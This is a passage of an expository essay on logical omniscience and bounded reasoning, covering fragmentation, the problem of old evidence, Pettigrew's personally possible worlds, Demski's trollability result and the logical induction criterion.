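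With several rows, Elga and Rayo can limit the requirement that Watson respect an obvious entailment to situations where he has the relevant sentences in mind. In other situations, he may give some probability to worlds where words like "and" and "not" don't work as usual. Suppose someone offers him a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. The bet looks attractive until he notices that one half of the sentence is true only if it is sunny, and the other half only if it is windy and not sunny. Each time he attends to a part of the sentence, he conditions every row on how the connectives work there. Eventually his credence in the whole sentence is 0, and he declines the bet. Thinking can therefore be worth the effort for Watson, which it never is for a logically omniscient agent.

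Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, object that this only moves the problem inside the fragments. Each fragment is a set of possible worlds, so it contains every consequence of what is in it. If a student has two premises and a few general rules of inference in the same fragment, then in that fragment she knows everything that follows from them, however long the derivation. Even two premises and the rules for "not" and "if" can produce extremely complicated conclusions.

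A defender could say that she never has even a couple of premises and a rule in one fragment, but then we can't explain how she manages the simplest inference. Or he could say that she knows a general rule but fails to recognise some instances of it. That happens with long formulas, but it is hard to see how someone who knows the rule and understands "A" and "if A, then B" could fail to see that it applies. Elga and Rayo can also say that she isn't attending to the conclusion. Bjerring and Tang reply with a person who is attending to S, to T and to "S and T", and who knows the rule for "and". It would be odd if she couldn't attend to "T and (S and T)".

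The objection seems right about anyone who accepts the rules as general truths, as first-year logic students do. Fragmentation can explain why someone fails to combine facts from different parts of her life. It is less able to explain why someone who is considering all the premises together fails to work out the conclusion.

Schwarz also objects that the fragmentation models he knows of don't explain why people can often put two or three facts together but not seven or eight. He describes explaining to his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b is 10a + b, which equals 9a + (a + b). Since 9a is divisible by 3, the number is divisible by 3 exactly when a + b is. The explanation only made explicit what she already knew. He says she couldn't have answered at any point that she hadn't known what he was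 telling her.

Chess provides an even clearer case. Schwarz makes a move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two. He knows that the opponent's bishop can go to the crucial square, which replies he would then have, and what would follow each of them. He has all the information but doesn't put it together. It doesn't help to represent him, as some formal theories do, as giving credence to a logically impossible world in which his move is safe. In that world, either the bishop can't move to the square or its move poses no threat, and neither describes what he is thinking.

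For Schwarz, the failure is therefore one of access, not ignorance. People store information in many formats, and they may be unable to find what they need or convert it into a form they can act on. He would like a model that drops the assumption of instant access without committing to the details of human psychology, but he isn't sure that one exists. This account fits chess very well, but it fits a remote digit of pi less well. A person who knows the definition of pi hasn't stored the digit anywhere, so "access" has to include a calculation that she may never finish. In both cases, though, she lacks the result of mental work that the standard theory leaves out.

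### Is the ideal reasoner reasoning?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo goes further in *Against strong bayesianism*, a 2020 LessWrong post. He argues against the view that Bayesian theory defines an ideal of rationality which should shape how we think about less capable agents, whether human or artificial. He does not object to Bayesian statistics.

Ngo adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block about a machine called Blockhead, which consists of a gigantic lookup table. Suppose the table lists the best action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe. For the next million years, Blockhead will behave exactly like an ideal agent. But we would learn almost nothing about intelligence by studying it, because it only looks up answers. So an idealised version of a process can be a different kind of thing from the process itself.

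Ngo thinks this is true of the ideal Bayesian. His example is a Solomonoff inductor, an imaginary reasoner that takes every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the world. To update on an observation, it has to know what each hypothetical universe would be like up to that moment. Ngo describes this as simulating every possible universe, which he doesn't consider thinking in any reasonable sense of the word.

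Ngo also doubts that trying to be more like this ideal helps anyone. In a dialogue in the post, Alice takes the advice literally. She asks whether she should refuse to change her mind when she reconsiders something she saw last year, since an ideal Bayesian would already have taken account of it. She also asks whether she should think up as many sceptical hypotheses as she can, and calculate her credences to as many digits as possible. Each time, Bob the Bayesian tells her not to be silly. Bob ends up recommending only habits like starting from base rates and thinking in degrees of belief, which Ngo argues we can defend on their own merits.

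Several readers objected that the argument would also rule out useful abstractions. One pointed out that computer scientists learn about real algorithms by studying how they behave as inputs grow without limit, and that physicists learn about real gases by imagining infinitely many particles. Ngo admitted that he had no general rule for telling good abstractions from bad ones. But he thinks it is easy to overrate the mathematics when nobody has tested an abstraction against the thing it describes, because proofs look like progress. Another commenter noted that limits can mislead even in computer science, where the known methods for multiplying matrices that are fastest in the limit are impractical.

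Another reply is that the theory is a useful fiction. Economists need to model people as having coherent beliefs and preferences to state ideas like costly signalling precisely. Ngo expects this approach to work in simple models, where we can list the states, but thinks that in complicated ones most of the insight comes from considering how the agents actually think. He compares calling real agents "boundedly rational" to calling real animals "boundedly sized", which would treat an infinitely large animal as the natural starting point for zoology.

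The best reply compares the ideal Bayesian to a Carnot engine, the most efficient heat engine theoretically possible. A good engine designer knows the equations, even though they can't improve a car by themselves. One commenter gave an example from his work on a company's spelling and grammar checker. He realised that the code was in effect combining a prior with evidence, and he couldn't see why two exponents in it should differ. They differed because the developers had tuned them on data that overlapped with their test data, and correcting this improved the program.

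That is a success, and it suggests Ngo is too dismissive of the ideal as a way to find mistakes. But it involved a problem that someone had already reduced to a prior and some evidence. The Carnot comparison is less convincing for reasoning in general. Carnot's limit depends on the temperatures between which an engine works, so a designer whose engine runs between 600 and 300 kelvin knows that at most half of the heat can become work. The corresponding limit for a reasoner would depend on her time and memory. Logical omniscience sets the same limit of no logical errors for everyone, so Watson can't use it to work out how well he could have done in the seconds before noon.

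## Can learning a theorem be treated as Bayesian updating?

Watson could learn the answer to Moriarty's logic problem from a note. A logically omniscient agent can't learn it from a note or from anything else, because her credence in the answer is already 1. If T is a theorem, "H and T" has the same credence as H, so conditioning gives

P(H given T) = P(H and T) / P(T) = P(H) / 1 = P(H)

and a proof never changes her mind about anything. Mathematicians do change their minds when they see proofs. To treat a proof as evidence, we have to let the agent start with a credence below 1 in T, and we then need a new account of which credences are coherent.

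### Mercury's orbit

The philosopher Clark Glymour showed in 1980 that this matters for science too. His best-known example is Mercury, whose perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the Sun, moves a little with each orbit. Newtonian mechanics explains most of this movement by the pull of the other planets, but leaves about 43 arcseconds per century unexplained. Astronomers had known of the discrepancy since 1859 and had searched without success for a planet inside Mercury's orbit that could explain it. In November 1915 Einstein found that general relativity entails the missing amount, and physicists have counted this as strong evidence for the theory ever since.

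Let H be general relativity and E the fact about Mercury's orbit. By 1915 everyone concerned was certain of E, so P(E) was 1 and P(H given E) was equal to P(H). By this calculation, E gave the theory no support. This is called the problem of old evidence. *The Problem of Old Evidence* quotes a book by Jan Sprenger and Stephan Hartmann that uses Mercury as the textbook case.

Even if astronomers were only nearly certain of E, conditioning on it would barely change their credence in H. Jeffrey proved in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that the change can't exceed 1 − P(E). If P(E) is 0.99 and P(H) is 0.3, credence in H rises to at most 0.303.

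One reply is to ask what a physicist's credences would have been if she hadn't known about Mercury. E would then have been improbable and would have strongly supported H. This is a sensible explanation of why E is good evidence, but it doesn't explain why anyone's confidence should have risen in November 1915. Einstein had known about the anomaly for years. That month he learned that H entails E, which a logically omniscient agent would have known as soon as she understood the theory.

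Ellery Eells later distinguished several versions of the problem. If the theory came before the evidence, it gained support when the evidence arrived, and it hardly matters that everyone knows the evidence now. The Mercury case is harder because the evidence was decades old when the theory appeared.

### Entailment as an ordinary sentence

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Garber proposed that the physicist conditions on the sentence "H entails E". He treats this sentence as atomic, meaning that it has no internal structure that the rules of probability take into account. The physicist can therefore coherently give it a credence of 0.4, as she could with "it will rain".

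If that were all, the sentence might as well be about rain. Garber connects it to entailment with a condition based on modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer B from A together with "A entails B":

P(A and "A entails B") = P(A and B and "A entails B")

In other words, she gives no credence to the case in which A is true, A entails B, and B is false.

Suppose a physicist is certain of E and has these credences:

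| | H entails E | H doesn't entail E |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| H is false | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Her credence in H is 0.3. When she learns that H entails E, she keeps only the first column, and her credence in H rises to 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. This requires a separate sentence about entailment. As Pettigrew points out, learning only that "H is true and E is false" is false would give her no new information, because she was already certain of E.

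Garber's agent still has to be certain of every tautology, including those that contain entailment sentences, so in general her credences are as hard to check for coherence as before. But Garber applies the theory to one problem at a time, with a small language for each. A language with three atomic sentences needs a truth table of only eight rows, so in practice the agent can work out what coherence requires.

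The drawback is that "entails" means very little to her. She can be certain that A entails B and that B entails C, give credence 0.1 to "A entails C", and still satisfy Garber's condition. We could add a rule to exclude this, and then more rules for other patterns of inference. But each rule requires her to know more logic, and with enough of them she would be logically omniscient again.

### When should an entailment count in a theory's favour?

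Garber's condition also allows learning the entailment to lower her credence in H. If the top row of the table were 0.1 and 0.2, and the bottom row 0.3 and 0.4, her credence would again start at 0.3 but would fall to 0.25.

Learning that a theory implies a true result should sometimes lower an agent's confidence in the theory. In Jeffrey's example, a theory of acupuncture turns out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift, the increase in light's wavelength as it moves away from a massive body. A reader should then trust the theory less, because a theory of acupuncture that implies this probably implies everything, and so contradicts itself. In general, learning that H entails E supports H exactly when the agent thought the entailment more likely if H is true than if H is false.

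Jeffrey, with help from David Lewis, John Etchemendy and Calvin Normore, looked for a more informative condition. Newton expected his theory to explain the tides before he knew all the facts about them. Let S be the proposition that H implies some answer to a question, such as when the tide is highest, and T the proposition that H implies the correct answer. Learning T raises the credence in H if two conditions hold:

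- The agent isn't already sure that H implies nothing false about the question.
- Learning S alone wouldn't lower her credence in H.

In the proof, a true H can't imply a wrong answer, so P(H and T) = P(H and S). By the second condition, P(H and S) is at least P(H) × P(S). By the first, P(S) is greater than P(T). So P(H and T) is greater than P(H) × P(T), which means T supports H. If P(H) is 0.3, P(S) is 0.8, P(T) is 0.4, and H and S are independent, learning T doubles the credence in H to 0.6. The acupuncture theory fails the second condition because implying anything about the red shift makes it suspect.

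John Earman proposed other sufficient conditions in 1992. In 2015 Hartmann and Branden Fitelson replaced "entails" with "explains", so that the connection between theory and evidence need not be deductive, and also took the theory's best rival into account. They distinguished four cases, depending on whether H explains E and whether the rival does. Their conditions require credence in H to be at least as high in each case where H explains E as in either case where it doesn't, and strictly higher in most of these comparisons. It follows almost immediately that learning that H explains E raises the credence in H. But someone who doubts that explaining a known fact should make a theory more credible will probably doubt these conditions too.

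Sprenger's solution, also from 2015, combines logical learning with the earlier idea of imagining that E is unknown. Suppose that, if a physicist hadn't known about Mercury's orbit, she would have had credence 0.3 in H and, independently, 0.5 in "H explains E". Suppose also that she would have been certain to see E if H were true and explained it, and would have given E probability 0.2 otherwise. Taking E into account, her credence in H is 0.56. When she learns that H explains E, it rises to 0.68. Mercury's orbit itself accounts for part of the total rise from 0.3, which it doesn't do in Garber's table.

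*Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that both of the 2015 solutions are "either unsound or under-motivated". In *Putting on the Garber Style?*, Howson goes further. He thinks no approach like Garber's can solve the problem, and that the standard theory already has a straightforward solution, which Roger Rosenkrantz pointed out.

Garber's approach can explain why Einstein's confidence rose when it did, but not why E supports H for everyone. Suppose a physics student today reads about Mercury in the morning and learns general relativity in the afternoon, in a lecture that begins with the calculation of the orbit. She never has a credence in the theory without knowing that it entails E, so she has no later discovery to condition on, yet the orbit is surely evidence for her as well.

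### Worlds a person hasn't ruled out

Hacking had already proposed a more radical change in 1967. The betting and accuracy arguments depend on which worlds we count as possible. Hacking counts the personally possible worlds, meaning those the person hasn't yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means.

Pettigrew defends this choice by comparing it with stricter ones. If only the actual world counted, anyone who backed a losing horse would be irrational. That is too harsh, because she couldn't have known which horse would win. It seems equally harsh to call someone irrational because her choice is worse in every logically possible world, if she had no way of seeing this yet. Pettigrew takes being rational to mean doing the best you can with your limited resources and perspective.

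On this view, the bettor who paid $50 for a bet that 8,633 is prime did nothing wrong. She hadn't ruled out the world where she would win $50 or the one where she would lose $50. Once she multiplies 89 by 97 and gets 8,633, only the losing world is left, so her credence that the number is prime has to be 0.

Pettigrew considers three sentences, A, B and C, where C is the sentence "A or B". At first, the person in his example hasn't looked at how the sentences are built, so every combination of truth values is possible for her.

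| What she has learned | Worlds left | What coherence requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the sentences are related | 8 | Each credence is between 0 and 1 |
| C is "A or B" | 4 | P(C) is at least P(A), at least P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) |
| A and B can't both be true | 3 | P(C) = P(A) + P(B) |

In the first row, she can coherently be less confident of C than of A, although A entails C. The usual laws of probability come to apply to her one at a time, as she learns the logical facts they depend on.

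Sinan Dogramaci objects that such a view is empty, because any sentence might be false in somebody's worlds, so there is nothing that everyone must be certain of. Pettigrew replies that the rule still applies to each person individually. He has taught logic many times and has often proved that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p". If some lapse left him with credence 0.5 in that result, he would violate the rule.

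### Updating when no sentence states what you learned

Sometimes a person already has a credence in the theorem she learns and can condition on it. But the person in the table had credences only in A, B and C, and none of these states that C is "A or B". We could add a sentence that says so, but she would then have to learn how that sentence relates to the others, and the same problem would arise again.

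Pettigrew therefore uses a more general rule, known as superconditioning:

1. Give each world a weight, so that the weights sum to 1 and reproduce her present credences. Her credence in A, for example, must equal the total weight of the worlds where A is true.
2. When she learns something, remove the worlds it rules out.
3. Rescale the remaining weights so that they sum to 1, and read off the new credences.

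In his example, she knows that C is "A or B" and has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. She is drawing up a truth table that will show whether A and B are true together.

| A | B | C | Weight before | Weight after learning that A and B aren't both true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 2/12 | 0 |
| True | False | True | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| False | True | True | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| False | False | False | 3/12 | 3/10 |

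Her new credences are 1/10 in A, 3/5 in B and 7/10 in C, and the first two now add up to the third. If she had learned instead that A and B are both true, all three credences would have risen to 1.

Lewis's betting argument for conditioning extends to this rule, and so does the accuracy argument that resembles Joyce's. Anyone whose plan fits no set of weights can be led to accept bets that together lose money in every world she considers possible. The arguments of Brown and of Greaves and Wallace don't extend in the same way, because they use the agent's credences in individual worlds, which she may not have.

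In this example only one set of weights fits her credences, so the rule fully determines her update. Often several sets fit, and the rule determines much less. Suppose she has credence 1/2 in each of A, B and C and hasn't yet noticed that C is "A or B". If she weights all eight worlds equally, learning the connection raises her credence in C to 3/4. If she instead puts half the weight on the world where all three sentences are true and half on the world where all three are false, her credence in C stays at 1/2. Both weightings satisfy the rule, so it doesn't determine how much this logical discovery should change her credence in C.

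### Which worlds has a logic student ruled out?

Pettigrew begins with a first-year student who has just learned to draw truth tables and is asked about Peirce's law, (((p → q) → p) → p). It is a tautology, but she is surely not irrational for being unsure of it before she draws the table. Suppose she thinks the formula has a 0.9 chance of being true in each of the four rows, independently of the others. Her credence that it is true in all four is then 0.66. As she checks each row and finds the formula true, ordinary conditioning raises her credence to 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and finally 1.

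But the student already knows that "X → Y" is false when X is true and Y is false, and true otherwise. If we treat this knowledge as we treated the discovery that C is "A or B", it removes every world in which the rule fails for any of the three arrows in the formula. Peirce's law is true in all the worlds that remain, so she would have to be certain of it before drawing the truth table. We would then face the problem of logical omniscience again.

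Pettigrew considers a similar objection, that a sentence might be true in all of a person's worlds without her realising it. He answers that this can't happen, because a world is excluded only when her own mental activity rules it out, and she can't rule out a world without noticing. On this view, the student knows a general rule but hasn't yet used it to rule out the worlds where Peirce's law fails.

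This protects the student, but it means we have to supply the set of personally possible worlds to the theory, since we can't calculate it from the rules and premises she knows. Pettigrew accepts this. Bayesians usually say how to respond to an input and leave others to explain how it arrives, and he treats logical reasoning, like eyesight, as a source of inputs.

How we specify a person's worlds also affects whether she can compute what coherence requires. If she has a short list of them, a computer can quickly check whether any weights on those worlds fit her credences. If we describe them only as the worlds compatible with a long list of facts, the check is the same NP-complete problem as before.

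### Is it worth thinking?

Hacking's approach seems to make laziness rational. Someone who never does any logic rules out no worlds, so almost any credences she has will be coherent. Hacking and Pettigrew answer with Good's theorem that free evidence never lowers expected utility. Thinking takes time and effort, but a person ought to do it if the expected improvement in her decisions outweighs them.

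This lets us describe the bet on a remote digit of pi properly. Ten worlds are possible for the bettor, one for each value of the digit, and her credence of 1/10 in each is coherent. With a prize of $10 she should still guess, because computing the digit costs her $50. With a prize of $100, a guess is worth $10 and computing the digit is worth $100 − $50 = $50, so she should compute it. The two options are equally good when the prize is about $56.

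Pettigrew adds that accuracy can also be a reason to think, if we say how much a given improvement in accuracy is worth. If several sets of weights fit a person's credences, he doesn't criticise her for not thinking unless thinking does better on all of them.

The result fits our ordinary judgements quite well. Someone who doubts that "neither A nor B" implies "not A" deserves criticism, because she could check it in seconds. A logic teacher deserves criticism for doubts that would be reasonable in her students, because the proof takes her less effort. A reasoner who could think without any effort ought to know all of logic, though she would still have to look outside to learn whether it is raining. Pettigrew can therefore keep logical omniscience as a requirement on ideal agents while explaining why it doesn't apply to us.

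The rule is hard to apply because working out whether thinking is worthwhile takes thought as well. This is easy for the digit of pi, where there is only one computation to consider and its price is known. But a chess player could examine thousands of lines, and working out the expected value of examining each one would take far longer than examining a few. Pettigrew could answer, as Savage did, that the rule is a standard for judging her choices, not a method for making them. We can then say that Watson was wrong to ignore the note, but the rule doesn't help a chess player decide what to think about next.

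### Fewer sentences or fewer steps

Haim Gaifman's 2004 proposal limits the language instead of the worlds. The agent reasons within a finite set of sentences, and her credences have to respect only the entailments she can establish using only sentences in that set. If the set contains "8,633 is prime" but nothing about multiplying 89 by 97, she may give the claim credence 0.5. When she adds "89 × 97 = 8,633", she has to lower her credence to 0.

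She can compute what this requires for a small set. For a large one, the truth tables grow as before, and Gaifman's agent also needs a way to choose which sentences to include. Because Pettigrew uses Good's theorem, he doesn't have to claim that all of a person's logical reasoning at a given time happens in one restricted language. He leaves open how people learn logical facts.

Mattias Skipper and Jens Christian Bjerring object that Hacking makes logical ignorance rational without describing what ordinary people can and can't infer. They hold a person answerable only for conclusions she could reach within the number of reasoning steps she can manage. Someone who can manage five steps is answerable for a conclusion that takes five, but not for one that takes fifty.

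This rule has to concern what she can reach from her current state, because credences that respect every single step also respect long proofs. A conclusion within her reach may still be very hard to find. If she could apply any of twenty rules at each of five steps, there would be 3.2 million possible sequences. Pettigrew regards this work as complementary to his own, because Skipper and Bjerring describe how a person arrives at a logical truth, while he describes what she should do with her credences once she has it.

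### Proofs in a misleading order

Suppose a reasoner conditions on theorems as she learns them. She has credence 1/2 in each of two sentences of arithmetic, X and Y, and considers them independent, so each of the four combinations of truth values has credence 1/4. A proof of "X implies Y" removes the combination in which X is true and Y is false. X is true in only one of the three that remain, so its credence falls to 1/3. A proof of "Y implies X" would instead have raised it to 2/3.

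So far this is reasonable. Some people become less confident of the axiom of choice, a standard assumption of set theory, when they learn that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Problems arise when someone else chooses which theorems the agent sees.

Suppose Y is a theorem, but she doesn't know this. Then "X implies Y" is also a theorem, whatever X is about. A prover who knows many such theorems can show her "X implies Y₁", "X implies Y₂" and so on, without proving any Y on its own. If she considers each Y an independent even chance, each implication halves the odds of X. Her credence in X falls to 1/3, then 1/5, then 1/9, and reaches 1/1,025 after ten implications.

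The prover can then raise her probability for X by using sentences that the axioms refute. If Z is such a sentence, "Z implies X" is a theorem, and learning it doubles her odds for X. Twenty such implications take her probability from 1/1,025 to 1,024/1,025. Everything the prover has told her is true, but none of it has any real bearing on X.

The AI researcher Abram Demski proved in 2016 that this can happen to a wide class of reasoners, and gave the result the title *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. The simplest version, due mainly to Scott Garrabrant, has four conditions:

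- A program can compute the reasoner's credences.
- They obey the laws of propositional logic.
- No theorem has credence 0.
- The reasoner responds to each theorem by conditioning on it.

The prover can then push the credence in any sentence arbitrarily close to either 0 or 1, unless that credence is already 0 or 1.

The proof depends on the prover always being able to find a suitable Y. If P(Y given X) were above 1/2 for every theorem Y and at most 1/2 for every Y that the axioms refute, the program that computes her credences would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. No program can do that, whatever answers it gives for sentences that the axioms leave undecided. So, given X, either some theorem has a credence of 1/2 or less, or some refutable sentence has a credence above 1/2, in which case its negation is a theorem with a credence below 1/2. Either way, the prover has a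 theorem that at least halves the odds of X. The updated credences meet the same four conditions, so the prover can find another such theorem.

Demski's own version concerns a reasoner who conditions on "T is provable" instead of on T, and whose credences obey a logic of provability in which everything provable is true. The prover can lower the reasoner's credence in X if she is unsure whether the axioms refute X, and raise it if she is unsure whether they prove X. For some undecidable sentences she will always be unsure of both, so the prover can forever keep her credence in them swinging between near 0 and near 1. Her credence in a decidable sentence settles when she sees the proof, but it may be close to 0 just before then.

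Demski later criticised some of his own assumptions in *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, calling this model of bounded rationality highly questionable. But Garrabrant's version doesn't need the logic of provability, so the problem remains for anyone who conditions on theorems directly.

Demski is less worried about a hostile prover than that a reasoner might mislead herself by looking at proofs in an unfortunate order. One reader suggested that her credence in X would stay within a narrower range if each theorem counting against X were matched by one counting against "not X", but nobody has shown that an ordinary search for proofs would keep this balance.

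A more natural defence is to consider how the theorems were chosen. If someone shows you only the red balls from a pit, you shouldn't conclude that all the balls are red. A reasoner who expected the prover to keep finding implications against X could discount them in advance. Demski hadn't found a good way to model this. *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* sketches a result suggesting that the manipulation is fairly easy. The prover doesn't have to halve the odds each time, so it may need less computing power than the original proof suggests.

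### A prior with a floor and a ceiling

*An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a way around the result that Sam Eisenstat found in 2018. His reasoner imagines someone announcing sentences one at a time, drawing each at random from a fixed distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability. If a sentence contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic, the announcer discards it and draws again. The reasoner's credence in X is the probability that X is ever announced.

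When the agent sees a proof of T, she conditions on more than T. If T is the seventh theorem she has seen, she conditions on "the seventh sentence announced is T". This is still ordinary Bayesian updating, but on more specific evidence, so Garrabrant's argument no longer applies.

Until she has settled X, the next sentence is X with probability at least μ(X), so her credence in X can't fall below μ(X). In the same way, "not X" might come next, so her credence in X can't rise above 1 − μ(not X). If μ(X) and μ(not X) are both 0.01, nobody can push her credence below 0.01 or above 0.99 without proving or refuting X.

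Her credences also converge, even for sentences that she never sees proved or refuted. We can choose a large finite set of sentences such that, in the imagined sequence, X or "not X" is almost certain to turn up before anything outside the set. Only finitely many logical connections hold among the sentences in the set, so after some point she sees no new ones, and later theorems can hardly change her credence in X. The limit depends on which theorems she eventually sees, not on their order. If she eventually sees every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limit is fully coherent.

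A program can compute these credences to any accuracy we like. An earlier prior of Demski's also drew sentences at random, but it required each new sentence to be consistent with the others in full logic, which no program can check. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* explains that Eisenstat's prior is easier to approximate because the imagined sequence will almost certainly have included either X or its negation by some point. But testing for contradictions in propositional logic can still take exponential time, so computing the credences may be impractical.

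The protection is also weak for most sentences, because the probabilities in μ sum to 1. At most 100 sentences, for example, can have a probability of 0.01 or more. A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a version of the argument in drawings, pointed out that for any margin we choose, the agent's credence in all but finitely many sentences can still come within that margin of both 0 and 1. We can set narrower limits for the sentences we decide in advance matter most, but there is no natural way to do this for an infinite family of similar sentences, such as the separate cases of a proof by induction.

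Eisenstat's reasoner doesn't learn anything about the prover either. Even after a thousand implications chosen to discredit X, she expects the next sentence to come from the same fixed distribution as the first. *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* still rates logical induction, which doesn't revise credences by conditioning, as the best available treatment of logical uncertainty.

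## What can replace updating while a reasoner is still working things out?

If a reasoner conditions on theorems, her first credences commit her in advance to a response to every proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) drops this commitment and weakens the betting argument for coherence until a computer can meet its requirements. The reasoner writes down new credences every day, and the only condition is that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money from her while risking a limited amount.

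### Sentences as shares

Each sentence of arithmetic has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credence in a sentence is the price in dollars at which she will buy or sell its shares. If her credence in Goldbach's conjecture on day 40 is 0.98, anyone can buy its shares from her or sell them to her that day at 98 cents each.

The reasoner learns theorems from a slow deductive process, a program that adds finitely many sentences to a public list each day. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

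The betting strategies are called traders, and they are programs too. On day n a trader produces an order to buy or sell certain numbers of shares, and the order can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. The trader must produce the order in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The order must also vary continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't abruptly switch it from buying to selling.

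A trader can be useful without any mathematical knowledge. For example, one simple trader compares the price of a sentence S with the price of "not not S", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one.

We need to value a trader's shares before anyone knows which sentences are true, and some sentences of arithmetic are never settled. Garrabrant and colleagues value the shares in every world that is still plausible on the day of the valuation. A plausible world gives each sentence a truth value, obeys the truth-table rules for words like "and" and "not", and makes everything on the public list true. It may still contradict arithmetic in ways that the list doesn't yet rule out.

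A trader exploits the reasoner if two things hold across all days and all the worlds plausible on those days:

- Its cash and shares together are never worth less than some fixed amount, such as −$5.
- There is no upper limit on what they are worth.

A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits the reasoner. A computable sequence of daily prices that meets this criterion is called a logical inductor.

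Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem joins the list on day 10, the trader never loses more than $4.50. From then on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day for ever and exploits the reasoner.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose the axioms prove "S or T" but prove neither S nor T, and a trader spends $5 on ten shares of S at 20 cents each and ten of T at 30 cents each. Once "S or T" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are together worth at least $10.

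The person who lost $50 by betting that 8,633 is prime was open to a Dutch book, but she didn't violate this criterion, because her loss was finite. A reasoner can be ignorant of any particular logical fact and still satisfy the criterion. She violates it only if she keeps making a kind of mistake that an efficient program could profit from indefinitely.

### Finding prices that nobody can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a program that produces such prices. It works in four steps.

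1. **List the traders.** No program can check whether another program always finishes in time. So the construction pairs every program with every time limit of the permitted kind and stops the program when its time runs out. If it hasn't produced a valid order by then, it doesn't trade that day. Every efficient trader is somewhere on this list, and the kth one starts trading on day k.
2. **Cap their budgets.** Each trader gets copies with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. A copy scales down any order that could lose more than its budget in a plausible world. A trader that exploits the reasoner has limited losses, so a copy with a large enough budget trades exactly as the original does.
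3. **Combine them.** The program adds up all the orders, after multiplying those of trader k with budget b by 1/2^(k+b). With these weights, the possible losses of all the copies sum to at most $2. If one copy gained without limit, the combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of the gain and lose at most $2 on the others, so it would gain without limit too.
4. **Set the prices.** The program looks for prices at which the combined trader can hardly gain anything in any world.

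The last step looks circular, because the order depends on the prices and the prices have to suit the order. Brouwer's fixed point theorem solves this. Any continuous rule that moves points within a solid cube leaves at least one point where it was. Here a point is a list of prices for the sentences that the combined trader might trade today. The rule raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number it would sell, stopping at 0 or 1. If the rule leaves a price unchanged, the trader is either not trading that sentence, buying it at $1 or selling it for nothing, and it can't make money from any of these.

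A computer can find prices close to such a point by trying lists of fractions in turn. On day n it stops when the combined trader can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. These amounts add up to at most $1 over all days, so the combined trader doesn't exploit the reasoner. By step 3, no efficient trader does either.

An example with two traders shows how prices are set. At a price of p, suppose trader 1 wants to buy 0.6 − p shares of a sentence X and trader 2 wants to buy 0.2 − p, where a negative number means selling. If no budget limits these trades and nobody else trades X, the traders' total weights are 1/2 and 1/4. Their combined order is (0.6 − p)/2 + (0.2 − p)/4, which is zero when p is about 0.47. At that price, trader 1 buys what trader 2 sells, so the reasoner takes no risk on X. If trader 2 keeps losing bets like this one, its copies start to run out of money, and later prices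 move towards what trader 1 would pay.

This wouldn't work if traders could react abruptly. A trader that bought one share whenever the price was below 50 cents, and otherwise sold one, would keep trading at every price.

### What follows from the criterion

Most of the theorems have the same kind of proof. If the prices lacked some good property, a trader could exploit the reasoner.

The price of every sentence converges. If the price of X went below 40 cents and above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could buy one share each time the price was low and sell it when the price was high, making at least 20 cents on each swing and never having more than one share at risk. The argument applies to any deductive process, so a selective prover can't keep a price swinging forever.

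The limits are also coherent. If the price of a theorem settled at 95 cents, a trader could buy a share every day after the proof appeared and gain 5 cents each time. Similar trades enforce the addition rule. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute gets a limit strictly between 0 and 1. The limit can't be 0 because a trader could buy one share when the price reached 50 cents, another when it reached 25, and so on, halving each time. If the price went to 0, the trader would collect unlimited shares for $1 in total, and in some plausible world each would be worth $1.

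A logical inductor therefore doesn't satisfy Gaifman's condition. If Goldbach's conjecture were true but unprovable, the price of each separate case would go to $1, while the price of the conjecture would stay below some bound less than $1. No computable process could avoid this and still have coherent limits.

Other programs also have coherent limits, but a logical inductor's main advantage is that it learns patterns before anyone proves the individual cases. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this in general, and each run takes much longer than the one before. Let the nth sentence be "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2". We can write this sentence down quickly, but the only way to prove it may be to run the program, which could take a million days. Even so, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to $1 as n grows. If the price kept falling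 below, say, 95 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy a share, wait for the proof and collect the profit. The long waits wouldn't reduce its profit, because the criterion sets no deadline.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the story of the mathematicians Ramanujan and Hardy. Ramanujan produced results without proofs. In their version, once Hardy has verified enough of them, he starts to believe new ones far beyond what he can check.

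The reasoner also learns how sentences are related. The prices of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" come to total about $1, even while she has no idea which is true. Her credences are therefore roughly coherent about such a pattern long before she can calculate the answers.

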